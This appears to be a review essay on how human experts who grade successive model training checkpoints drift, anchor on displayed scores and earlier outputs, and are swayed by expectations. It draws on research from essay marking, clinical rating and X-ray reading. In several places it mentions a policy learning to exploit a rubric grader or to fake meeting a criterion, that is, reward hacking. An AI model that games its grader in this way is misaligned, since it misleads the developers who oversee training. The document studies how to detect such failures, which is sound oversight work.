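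Pass/fail grading makes this problem worse, because the outputs are supposed to improve. With a pass rate of *p* and a random order, the mean run of identical grades is about 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2.0 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.1 at 80% and 5.6 at 90%. An attentive expert will therefore give longer runs of passes as the model improves. Long runs suggest autopilot only if they are longer than expected at the current pass rate.

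Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

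The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines spread the students' work over more days in the later batches. These figures do not prove that delay itself lowers agreement, because the later batches had both the longest delays and the annotators who had been labelling longest. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and able to confer, although the protocol had them work independently.

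These figures don't show the direction of any shift. Most of the disagreement was between negative and neutral, so at least one annotator had moved that boundary or become less consistent about it. If all three had moved it the same way, kappa would have stayed high.

### Severity from day to day and year to year

Severity itself has been studied longest in essay marking. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, review the earlier studies, most of which follow raters for only three to seven days. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found differences between rating days of 0.14 of a score point, or 24% of a standard deviation for a student of average ability. Leckie and Baird (2011) found no drift. De Moira and colleagues found that markers became more severe, but the change, though statistically significant, was negligible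 in practice. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009), which covers the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, found changes both in severity and in how raters used the scale.

If expert grades have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, as in the earlier example, Congdon and McQueen's difference corresponds to 2.4 points and that of Yeates and colleagues to 3.5. Leckie and Baird found a larger difference between markers, with the most lenient giving almost 4 points more on a 30-point scale than the most severe. Replacing a lenient expert with a severe one between two checkpoints could therefore lower the grades by up to 13% of the scale, even if neither expert's standard changed.

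Markers' severity can also drift towards the mean. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found this when they estimated the severity of markers of one exam essay in five successive periods. If severe markers relax while lenient ones tighten, the average of a stable panel stays about the same. The leaders of the marking tables were receiving feedback on severity at the time and passing it on, so this feedback may have caused some of the drift.

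Examination boards sometimes estimate how strict each rater is and adjust the scores accordingly. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, examined how long such estimates remain useful, with ratings from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. Zupanc and Štrumbelj quote an effect size from this study, a residual standard deviation of 0.61 on a 6-point scale for ratings of spoken English. This measures the scatter of individual ratings, not a shift over time, but it limits how soon anyone can detect a shift. An average of 100 such ratings is uncertain by about 0.06 points, and an average of ten by about 0.2, which is more than the day-to-day difference that Congdon and McQueen found.

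Raters can even drift in different directions on different criteria for the same essays. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable scoring in mathematics and slightly growing severity on short answers in English. On essays, raters became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait they were scoring. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, which is reassuring, though the company was assessing scoring in its own field of business. Opposite drifts can also cancel out in a test result because it combines many items. In checkpoint grading, each criterion can matter on its own, because developers use disagreement on single criteria to find out what the policy has learned to exploit.

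Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed 38,910 essays that 221 teachers marked over five years for Slovenia's school-leaving exam. A teacher's estimated severity in one year had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.55 with the same teacher's severity in another, which they read as evidence that severity is a partly lasting trait. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which follows the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014, concludes that individual raters are not stable and that prediction from one exam to the next is difficult, although not impossible. The two findings are closer than they sound, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one year's severity accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another year's. Some of the rest is error in the estimates, and Zupanc and Štrumbelj calculate that as little as 15% of the variation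 may be real change within a teacher.

They also found no drift in the teachers as a group, but their method could hardly have detected one. To separate severity from essay quality, the model makes the teachers' severities add up to zero, and the researchers fitted it to each year separately. If every teacher became harsher one year, the model would report weaker essays. The mean score stayed between 29.9 and 30.6 out of 50 throughout, but this shows that severity was steady only if essay quality was steady too, and the topic changed every year. As with the routine check, comparing raters with one another can't reveal drift they all share, which is the kind most likely to mislead developers.

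### Why a high correlation leaves room for drift

Clinicians in Ontario's children's mental health services seem to hold their standard well. They use the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale, which rates a child's impairment as 0, 10, 20 or 30 in each of eight areas. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) asked trained clinicians to score ten written case histories at certification, and again one and three years later. They correlated the scores with reference scores that the scale's author and a child psychiatrist had agreed on. Of 48 average correlations, 79% were above 0.95. Changes were small and went both ways. Among the clinicians who stayed to the end, the correlation for self-harm fell from 0.997 to 0.961 over three years, while the correlation for school rose from 0.947 to 0.972.

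However, a correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the reference scores for five cases are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 20, and a clinician who once matched them now gives 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30. The correlation is still exactly 1, although every child now appears a full step more impaired. Likewise, experts whose grades on a reference set keep a correlation of 0.95 from one month to the next could still have become harsher or more lenient. The mean difference from the reference scores would reveal the shift, and calculating it takes no extra grading. Ontario's certification rule guards against this by requiring clinicians to match the reference score in at least 80% of cases, but the published figures on stability are correlations.

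Other features of the study also favour a stable result. After three years, 193 of the 315 clinicians trained by the central team remained, but only 32 of the 140 trained by colleagues did. If those who left were the less careful raters, the later averages look better than they should. The clinicians also knew that the case histories were a test. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement was 0.90 on written cases like these and 0.66 on real case data. Experts may grade less carefully in the third month of routine grading than on an announced test.

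### Whether experts notice their own drift

The simplest remedy would be to show experts how they have been grading and let them correct themselves. Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) tried this in *On the same page* with 16 general practitioners who examined medical students at the University of Queensland. Each received a written summary of all the examiners' ratings from the previous 18 months, with a code identifying only their own. The examiners found the summary interesting and useful, but it had no significant effect on their ratings after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

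A simpler comparison gave some sign that the feedback had an effect. On one of the two types of case, the stricter examiners raised their ratings by 0.37 on a 7-point scale, while the lenient ones did not change significantly. This may not be a response to the feedback, because people with extreme averages tend to be less extreme the next time. The study also had no control group and only eight examiners who rated students both before and after the feedback, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Severity was unstable even before the feedback. The agreement between examiners' average ratings in 2012 and in early 2013 was 0.42 for one type of case and 0.18 for the other, where 1 would mean no change.

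Sturman and colleagues also asked the examiners to place themselves on a line from very lenient to very stringent. For the two types of case, they report correlations with measured severity of 0.29 and 0.67 before the feedback, and −0.52 and −0.80 afterwards. They conclude that the self-estimates were poor and became worse, but their detailed results describe the same figures as correlations with average ratings, which are lower for severe examiners. If so, the examiners who thought themselves stricter tended to be more lenient before the feedback, and the self-estimates were roughly right afterwards. Either way, the examiners misjudged themselves on one of the two occasions. An earlier study of family medicine examiners, which Sturman and colleagues cite, found a correlation of only 0.11 between perceived and actual severity. Asking experts whether they have become stricter is therefore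 a weak test of whether they have.

### The rater-state hypothesis

The work itself may also change how experts grade. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing conditions can alter which of two model outputs annotators prefer. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift, and a rater state confound when it affects the recorded preference. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less about people who rank ordinary answers.

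Their argument starts from the usual model of preferences, in which the probability of choosing output *y* over *y*′ depends on the difference between their scores. They let each score depend on the rater's state *s*:

probability of choosing *y* = σ(*r*(*x*, *y* | *s*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′ | *s*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability. The effects of random variation in raters' states around a stable standard mostly cancel as labels accumulate, but more labels will not remove the bias from a strained state that persists for weeks and pushes choices the same way.

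Shared conditions make averaging across raters less effective because they correlate the raters' errors. If those errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* raters is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent raters. With ρ at 0.3, ten raters are as precise as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that equivalent above about 3.3.

The formula also implies different effects on preferences and rubric grades. An equal shift in how a rater judges two outputs does not change which one they choose, so the hypothesis requires a state that changes which output looks better. For example, strained raters might favour answers that offer quick emotional comfort. Rubric grades have no second output to cancel the shift, so in checkpoint grading a state that only makes experts harsher would directly change *d*.

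Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, with effect-size thresholds for a first audit, and note that testing some of them requires data only developers have. In their planned pilot, they would look for a particular style of intense emotional validation in the outputs of publicly available models. They acknowledge that this measure has not yet been shown to be reliable or valid. Even a positive result would be hard to attribute to the raters, because a model can pick up a warm style in many ways.

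According to the paper, preference datasets usually lack any record of time on task, breaks, workload and the material a rater saw earlier. Developers who run their own expert grading sessions could test the idea more directly by logging all four and comparing them with the grades that the same experts give to repeated outputs.

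## How earlier outputs and displayed scores pull later grades

Even a rested, careful expert can grade an output differently because of what came before it. Researchers who study marking call it assimilation when a grade moves towards the previous ones and contrast when it moves away from them, as when an average answer looks poor after several excellent ones. A displayed score, such as the rubric grader's or a colleague's, can also pull the expert's grade towards it. Experts also revise their criteria as they learn what outputs can look like. These effects don't all push the measured gap the same way, and assimilation and contrast change direction when the model stops improving.

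### Assimilation and contrast

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) examines scores for an English writing task from a 2011 examination in one Chinese province. Over five days, 88 raters with teaching and marking experience gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays on a 20-point scale. A computer assigned the essays at random, so the quality of earlier essays did not predict the quality of the next. The researchers counted how many of a rater's last nine scores were high (16 or more) and estimated how that count affected the next score, controlling for the student's results elsewhere in the test and the rater's general leniency.

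An essay that followed nine high scores would be expected to score 1.79 points higher than an equally good essay that followed none, a difference of about 40% of a standard deviation. Nine high scores in a row were very rare. The more common difference between four high scores and one gives an effect of 0.59 points. Some of this may not be assimilation, because a lenient spell would raise both the last nine scores and the next one, and the analysis adjusts only for a rater's leniency over the whole job.

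The effect of nine high scores ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points across the 88 raters, seven of whom showed no clear effect. The effect was weaker in raters who had marked more exams of this kind and in those who rarely disagreed with their colleagues.

Attali (2011) found that the scores professional essay raters gave on a large standardised test tended to be pulled toward the previous score. The effect was weaker when more time passed between ratings. Damisch and colleagues found a similar pattern among gymnastics judges at the 2004 Olympics, with a partial correlation of 0.31 between an athlete's score and the previous athlete's after controlling for order of appearance.

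Most of the evidence for contrast comes from older experiments. Hales and Tokar (1975) found that college students gave the same mediocre essays higher marks after reading poor essays than after reading good ones. Hughes and colleagues found similar results with middling essays. Most such experiments used untrained raters who marked only a few essays, but Ramineni (2008) also found contrast in ratings from the US medical licensing exam, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. However, Yeates and colleagues found no contrast effect when they embedded videos among live students.

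The 2017 researchers suggest that assimilation is more likely when the items are similar, when judges feel confident, and when they lack the energy to compare carefully. All three conditions could easily hold for an expert who reads hundreds of answers to the same prompts from neighbouring checkpoints. Assimilation is therefore the better guess for checkpoint grading, but this is an extrapolation from essays.

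### How much improvement this can hide

Suppose an expert's grade is a weighted average of an output's true quality and the mean quality of recent outputs, *M*. The essay data put a rough ceiling on the weight of *M*. Each rater's average score was between 7.7 and 10.2, so the average high score must have been at least 5.8 points above the average of the rest. Replacing nine ordinary scores with nine high ones therefore raised the recent mean by at least 5.8 points and the next score by 1.79, which gives a weight of no more than about 0.3 for the raters as a group. The worked example uses this upper value:

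assimilation: *E* = 0.7*Q* + 0.3*M*

contrast: *E* = *Q* + 0.3(*Q* − *M*)

*M* is the mean quality of the previous three checkpoints, or of all previous checkpoints if there are fewer than three. At the first checkpoint, *M* equals *Q*. True quality rises by 4 points per checkpoint until the sixth and then stays at 70. The rubric grader's bias is always 2 points, so an expert unaffected by anchoring would record a gap of 2 points at every checkpoint.

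| Checkpoint | True quality | Grade with assimilation | Measured gap | Grade with contrast | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 54 | 52.8 | 3.2 | 55.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 58 | 56.2 | 3.8 | 59.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 62 | 59.6 | 4.4 | 64.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 66 | 63.6 | 4.4 | 68.4 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 70 | 67.6 | 4.4 | 72.4 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 70 | 68.8 | 3.2 | 71.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 69.6 | 2.4 | 70.4 | 1.6 |
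| 9 | 70 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 |

With assimilation, the expert records 17.6 points of a 20-point improvement, a loss of 12%. The loss is concentrated at the start, where the first real gain of 4 points is recorded as 2.8. The gap between real and recorded scores widens from 2 points to 4.4, which looks like grader decay, then levels off because the expert's frame of reference rises as fast as the model improves.

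When quality stops rising, the expert's grades keep rising for three more checkpoints and the gap closes again. This timing is a problem because Yang and colleagues saw their grader pull away from the reference model just after the reference score peaked. If a grader's bias began to grow at checkpoint 7, up to 2.4 points of that growth would be hidden. If quality fell, the expert would still have better outputs in mind, and assimilation would keep the grades too high.

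Contrast has the opposite effect. Each improved checkpoint looks better than it is beside its predecessors, so grades are too high during the climb and the gap narrows, which hides decay. After quality levels off, good outputs come to seem ordinary and grades drift down from 72.4 to 70. To a developer, the model would seem to be getting worse while the grader failed to notice.

For a steady rise of *s* points per checkpoint, a weight *w* and a memory of *k* checkpoints, the error settles at *ws*(*k* + 1)/2, here 0.3 × 4 × 2 = 2.4 points. The length of the memory matters most in this formula and is also the least certain. The essay studies examined the influence of only the previous nine essays. If the expert's memory is that short and each checkpoint supplies 100 outputs, only the first nine outputs after a change of checkpoint are affected, and the error in the checkpoint's mean is about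 0.06 points. Contrast between neighbours from the same checkpoint also has little effect on the mean, since an average answer loses marks after an excellent one and an excellent answer gains them after an average one. The danger is that weeks of reading slowly change the expert's idea of a typical answer, and there is much less marking research on that.

### Displayed scores

Tversky and Kahneman gave the name anchoring to the pull of a visible number on a person's own estimate, even when the number is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) outlines the usual explanation, which is that people start from the visible value and adjust too little away from it. (The name has nothing to do with anchor items, the outputs that experts grade twice.)

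Showing experts the rubric grader's score shrinks the gap that the routine check measures between their grades and the grader's. If the displayed score *G* has weight *v* in the expert's grade, the expert records (1 − *v*)*E* + *vG* instead of *E*, and the measured gap becomes (1 − *v*)(*G* − *E*), whichever way the model is moving. With *v* at 0.5, a grader whose bias grows from 2 to 8 points appears to go from 1 to 4. A false alarm caused by experts becoming harsher shrinks by the same proportion, so a displayed score makes any grader appear to agree with the experts more than it does.

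Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly people follow a model's suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing themes from a list of 20. One group worked without help. Another saw a list of themes that GPT-4 had suggested, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and a fourth found the suggested themes already highlighted on the form.

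Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When the suggestions were on the screen, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation, despite the note about the AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 by treating the workers' majority labels as correct. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as a list.

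Each group of workers moved towards the model whose suggestions it had seen. When the researchers repeated the listed-suggestions condition with another model, Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels matched each other only moderately, with an F1 of 0.62, so the workers cannot have been moving towards one correct set of labels, as they might have if the suggestions had simply reminded them of themes they had overlooked.

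The usual quality checks would not have caught the problem. Workers who saw suggestions took no less time than the others, reported more confidence in their answers, and failed the comprehension questions about as often. The damage also varied by theme. "Basing decisions on data" was applied to 4 excerpts in the unaided labels and to 19 in the labels from workers who saw GPT-4's list. In checkpoint grading, an error like this on a single criterion could hide that a policy had learned to fake meeting it.

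The participants were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might be more willing to reject a suggestion. A physician who knows the correct dose of a drug probably won't change a grade because of a displayed score, but may be easier to sway on whether an explanation is clear enough.

Seeing a colleague's grade pulls experts towards one another, not towards the grader. The gap between the experts and the grader changes only if that colleague is unusually harsh or lenient. The experts agree more, but their agreement is no longer evidence that they reached the same view independently.

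Rubric graders may need the same protection. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests language-model judges that can see earlier scores, and concludes that those scores compromise the independence of their evaluations. If developers put a previous checkpoint's score into the grader's prompt, the grader's bias could change between checkpoints for a reason unrelated to the policy.

### Criteria that change during grading

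*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) contradicts the idea that experts first settle their criteria and then apply them. In the study, nine practitioners with experience of building products on language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and uses those grades to choose automatic checks. They used it for up to 40 minutes to evaluate a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations in tweets.

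Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included one or two other words, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to failing outputs that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call the changes criteria drift and argue that more time might not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw.

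Developers keep the rubric fixed during a checkpoint campaign, so experts can't openly add criteria, but they can still change how they interpret a criterion such as "mentions the main risks". This criteria drift can widen or narrow the gap between the grader's scores and the experts' grades. An expert who has seen a policy name a risk without explaining it may begin to require the explanation, which lowers the grades and widens the gap. An expert who has seen the same small fault in fifty outputs may stop counting it, which raises the grades and narrows the gap. If the policy learned that fault because the grader overlooks it, the expert's growing tolerance will hide the decline in quality.

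When a grader's judgment changes, even for the better, their new grades are no longer comparable with those they gave earlier checkpoints. Shankar and colleagues recommend asking people to re-grade, or to rethink their criteria, whenever the outputs change. Training changes the outputs at every checkpoint, so following that advice strictly would be expensive.

Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a single short session with each person. Later studies follow people for longer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged language models' answers in several rounds. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, merged several criteria into a few general impressions, and shifted in their judgments between rounds. They could also give the same score for different reasons. One evaluator marked an answer down as out of date, another as incomplete and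 a third as off topic. The third round introduced a more analytical approach, which may explain some of the shift.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) addresses a problem very close to checkpoint grading. The researchers had people rate research ideas, fitted a model to the ratings as a snapshot of human criteria, and tuned an idea-generating system to that model. People then rated ideas in a second wave. The ideas appeared to have improved, and the researchers note that many studies would stop there. They used two drift-correction methods to test whether the later ideas still earned higher ratings after accounting for changes in the raters. A team faces the same problem when it trains a policy against a grader fitted to expert judgments from the start of the campaign.

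### Whether there was a standard to begin with

The definition of *d* assumes that experts held a standard at the start of the campaign and later moved away from it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this kind of assumption about the human feedback developers use in training. Drawing on sixty years of behavioural research, they argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

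The following examples come from outside AI. Converse (1964) found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People may choose option A over option B and yet give B the higher numerical rating. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which are the same fact. According to one account of political opinion, people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from the few that come to mind at the time. If experts grade this way, an excellent previous output or a displayed score would affect their grades by changing which considerations come to mind.

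Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two public datasets of human feedback. Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly have averaged out, so the size of the shift suggests that the inconsistent annotators also leaned in one direction. It does not prove that the remaining annotators were right, because consistent people may hold different views than inconsistent ones.

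The argument applies more to some criteria than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments of clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences, and they see the problem in value-laden, ambiguous or unfamiliar questions. Judgments of whether an answer gives the correct dose are stable, but judgments of whether it is suitably empathetic may not be. If not, the first session's grades are one sample of what the experts might have said and have no special status as the true standard. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing for stability by repeating items across sessions, rewording equivalent questions and randomising the order of presentation. They warn that repetition can't catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else.

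### When more information improves the grades

Hiding as much as possible from experts can be a mistake. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of having people choose the better of two responses. For each one, they trained a reward model on the resulting labels and averaged its scores on public benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
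|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for the case | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and language-model assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data in each set-up. Before the comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each subset and found that the scores differed by no more than 0.6 points. The step from 0.4 to 1.1 is about that size, so differences between the subsets could explain it, but the further step to 3.2 is too large for that. The measure is indirect because a better reward model suggests better labels but doesn't show how many are correct.

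This result is compatible with the crowdworker experiment because Schroeder and colleagues' workers saw a proposed answer to the question they had to decide, while the Skywork annotators mainly received tools for finding the answer, such as a search engine for checking facts and a language model that could run code. Under the protocol, the annotators could not rely entirely on a language model and were responsible for the final judgment. The distinction is imperfect because an assistant can offer a verdict unasked, and a guideline can hint at one, especially since the language model wrote the guidelines from records that distinguished the winning response from the losing one.

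### What to hide, what to show and when

Experts who grade checkpoints should therefore have whatever helps them establish the facts, but should not see anyone's verdict until they have recorded their own. The timings in the table follow from the evidence above, but no one has tested them as a procedure on successive checkpoints.

| Information | When the expert should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
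| Prompt, rubric, reference answer, search tools | From the start | Helps the expert check what is true |
| Language-model assistant | From the start, for facts and calculations only | Its verdict could import the rubric grader's own errors |
| Rubric grader's score and its decision on each criterion | After the session's grades are final | Shrinks the measured gap |
| Colleagues' grades | After the session's grades are final | Makes agreement look independent when it isn't |
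| Average scores of earlier checkpoints | After the campaign | Supplies a number to aim at, as well as a clue to checkpoint order |

Showing experts the grader's score right after they grade each output would protect their grade for that output but not for later ones. By the twentieth output, an expert would know, for example, that the grader is generous about partial answers, and might start to match or compensate for that generosity. Waiting until the end of the session to show the scores limits this effect, and waiting until the end of the campaign removes it.

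Some teams will want experts to reconsider their grades after seeing the grader's score, because that score sometimes reflects a sentence that a tired reader missed. These teams can keep two grades, locking the first before showing the score and storing any revision separately with a reason. They should use the first grade to calculate the gap between expert and grader. The revisions help identify which criteria the grader misapplies, and their average shift towards its score shows how strongly that score influences the experts. If nearly every revision moves towards the grader's score and few have a reason that points to something in the output, the experts are probably deferring to the number.

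Experts should also keep a written record of any change in how they interpret a criterion. For example, an expert who decides halfway through that "mentions the main risks" requires an explanation of each risk should note the date and the first output affected. The developers can then re-grade the earlier outputs on that criterion alone, without having to guess which grades came from which reading.

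## Expectations about later checkpoints, and blinding against them

An expert who never sees a score can still know which outputs came later. If a team grades each checkpoint soon after saving it, the expert knows that today's outputs come from a model with more training than last month's, and that training is supposed to improve them. Blinding hides which checkpoint produced each output, along with anything that would reveal it. The closest tested precedent comes from medicine, where specialists have scored X-rays taken years apart both with and without knowing their order.

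### Hope and suspicion

An expert who expects improvement tends to give later outputs the benefit of the doubt. If an answer names a risk without fully explaining it, the expert may assume the model had the right idea and pass the criterion. In the notation of the routine check, the experts' drift *d* becomes positive, the expert mean rises, and the measured gap narrows. An expert who has read about reward hacking may instead search later answers for tricks. Then *d* becomes negative and the gap widens.

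In this invented campaign, the grader's bias stays at 2 points for three checkpoints and then rises to 6. The hopeful expert adds one more point at each checkpoint after the first, and the suspicious expert subtracts one more.

| Checkpoint | True quality | Grader's mean | Gap with an unaffected expert | Gap with a hopeful expert | Gap with a suspicious expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
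| 2 | 63 | 65 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 66 | 68 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 67 | 71 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 67 | 73 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The hopeful expert's gap is the same at the end as at the start, so the expert misses 4 points of decay. The suspicious expert reports twice the real decay and dates its start to the second checkpoint, when the grader had not yet declined.

An expert who is suspicious of a later checkpoint may be right about every fault they find in it. Mahmoud and colleagues' training graders often accepted a related topic in place of the precise point, and an expert who looks for that mistake will find it. But the expert did not look as hard at the first checkpoint, so the same mistake did not lower the grade there.

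Expectations can also change during grading. Suppose the developers see the gap widen slightly in week six and mention it to the experts. The experts read the next batch more critically, the gap widens further, and the developers take this as confirmation.

### X-rays read in three ways

Rheumatoid arthritis gradually destroys joints. Drug trials measure the damage by having specialists score X-rays of patients' hands and feet at the start and again a year or more later. Researchers call the rise in a patient's score progression. Damage usually gets worse, so a specialist who knows which X-ray came second expects it to score higher.

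Readers can score the films in three ways. They can score single films in random order, without knowing which belong to the same patient. In paired reading, they see a patient's films together without knowing which came first. In chronological reading, they see them together in known order. For checkpoints, these correspond to grading each output on its own, grading two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt side by side without labels, and grading them side by side with labels.

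*Clinical trials in rheumatoid arthritis* (1997) compared reading X-ray films singly, in pairs with the order hidden, and in pairs with the order known. The films came from 284 patients in GRISAR, an Italian trial of cyclosporin A against conventional drugs. With each method, three radiologists agreed on a score for each of 32 joints in films taken 12 months apart, without knowing which drug the patient had received. Average progression was lowest when the order was hidden, higher for single films and highest when the order was known. Scores from single films had the widest spread, and they agreed only modestly with the other methods on the number of eroded joints and poorly on overall damage. Agreement between hidden and known order was about 0.7 on both measures, where 1 would be perfect.

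The GRISAR researchers then calculated that a trial would need 38.5% more patients if radiologists read the films in known order than if the order was hidden, to detect a given difference between two treatments in the number of newly eroded joints. For the damage score, it would need 11.8% more. The researchers chose hidden order for the trial itself. They acknowledge that some of the difference between methods could be ordinary inconsistency between sessions, because the radiologists scored the films only once with each method.

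Other studies have found a much larger effect of known order on the amount of progression. *Reading radiographs in chronological order, in pairs or as single films* (van der Heijde, Boonen and colleagues, 1999) reports two small experiments, with 10 and 12 patients. In the second, two observers scored four sets of films taken a year apart. They recorded 15.9 points of progression when they knew the order, 8.5 when they saw each date's right and left films together without knowing the order, and 8.3 with single films. Damage seemed to grow steadily when the order was known, but to level off after the first year with the other methods. A developer deciding whether a model has stopped improving faces the same question, and in this study the answer depended on whether the readers knew the order.

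Studies of osteoarthritis, in which cartilage wears away, mostly find more progression when readers know the order of the x-rays. *Ordered x-ray reads prove more sensitive for OA progression than paired reading*, an article on the radiology news site *AuntMinnie*, describes a conference study by Kloppenburg and colleagues. Two radiologists scored 20 patients and found narrowing in the hands of three (15%) when they knew the order and one (5%) when they didn't. That is a difference of only two patients, and the narrowing scores for the spine did not differ.

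*Is detection of disease modifying osteoarthritis drug treatment more effective* reports changes in knee cartilage over two years, which operators measured on magnetic resonance images of 352 participants in a drug trial. The operators recorded a change 35 micrometres lower when they knew which image was the baseline than when they did not. Expecting cartilage to wear away would bias measurements in that direction. But they made the blinded measurements after the trial's second year and the unblinded ones after its fifth. Their habits may have changed in between, so the 35 micrometres could include rater drift as well as the effect of expectation.

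### Seeing more, or seeing what one expects

Researchers disagree about whether the additional progression is real damage that readers are too cautious to record without knowing the order, or a product of readers' expectations.

Bruynesteyn, van der Heijde and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting radiological changes in rheumatoid arthritis that are considered important*, tested this against an outside standard. An international panel of experts judged which patients had worsened enough for a doctor to change the treatment. The researchers then checked which patients the scores identified as worse, using the smallest change that exceeds the disagreement between observers as the threshold. With the Sharp/van der Heijde scoring method, sensitivity (the share of the panel's cases that the scores identified) rose from 20% when the order of the films was hidden to 60% when it was known. With the Larsen/Scott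 method, it rose from 23% to 33%. Specificity, the share of the remaining patients whom the scores correctly left out, was 88% and 100% respectively when the order was known. The researchers concluded that readers in trials should preferably score films in known order.

Much of the gain came from a lower threshold for detecting change. Observers disagreed less when they read the films in known order, so the smallest detectable change on the Sharp/van der Heijde scale fell from 13.8 units to 5.0. The panel's judgment is also an imperfect way to settle this dispute, because its members may have known which film came first and so shared the expectation that the study set out to examine.

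*Chronological reading of radiographs in rheumatoid arthritis increases efficiency* (2014) has the longest series. Two experienced readers repeatedly scored films of 62 patients at five dates over 11 years, in known and in random order. Scores rose by 3.8 points a year on average, and known order added 0.4 points a year (*p* = 0.008). The standard error of the yearly rate was 0.30 in known order and 0.35 in random order, so the researchers estimate that reading in known order requires over 25% fewer patients for the same result. They conclude in their full title that chronological reading "does not lead to bias", because they consider a difference of about five points over 11 years small. The yearly rate was also higher for short series and for series that included the first film.

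This study's result on variability contradicts GRISAR, in which known order required more patients. The two studies differ in so many other ways (one year against eleven, a consensus of three readers against two independent ones, different scoring systems) that neither refutes the other. GRISAR's calculation also assumes that both methods would show the same difference between treatments. The number of patients needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of that difference, so if known order made real treatment differences look 18% larger, the 38.5% increase in patients would disappear.

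Lower variability is also weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because an expectation can reduce the spread of scores. Suppose a group of patients has not changed, and reading errors scatter the recorded changes around zero with a standard deviation of 5 units. A reader who believes that damage never heals records every apparent improvement as no change. The standard deviation then falls to 2.9, but the scores show an average worsening of 2.0 units when the true change is zero.

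Some trials turned this belief into a scoring rule. *Radiographic progression in rheumatoid arthritis* (Landewé and van der Heijde, 2005) mentions that readers in COBRA, a Dutch trial of combined drugs, knew the order of the films and were not allowed to record improvement. The films for the 2014 paper came from patients in the same trial. By 2005 the rule had become a problem, because new drugs seemed to repair some joints and a trial that used it could not detect repair.

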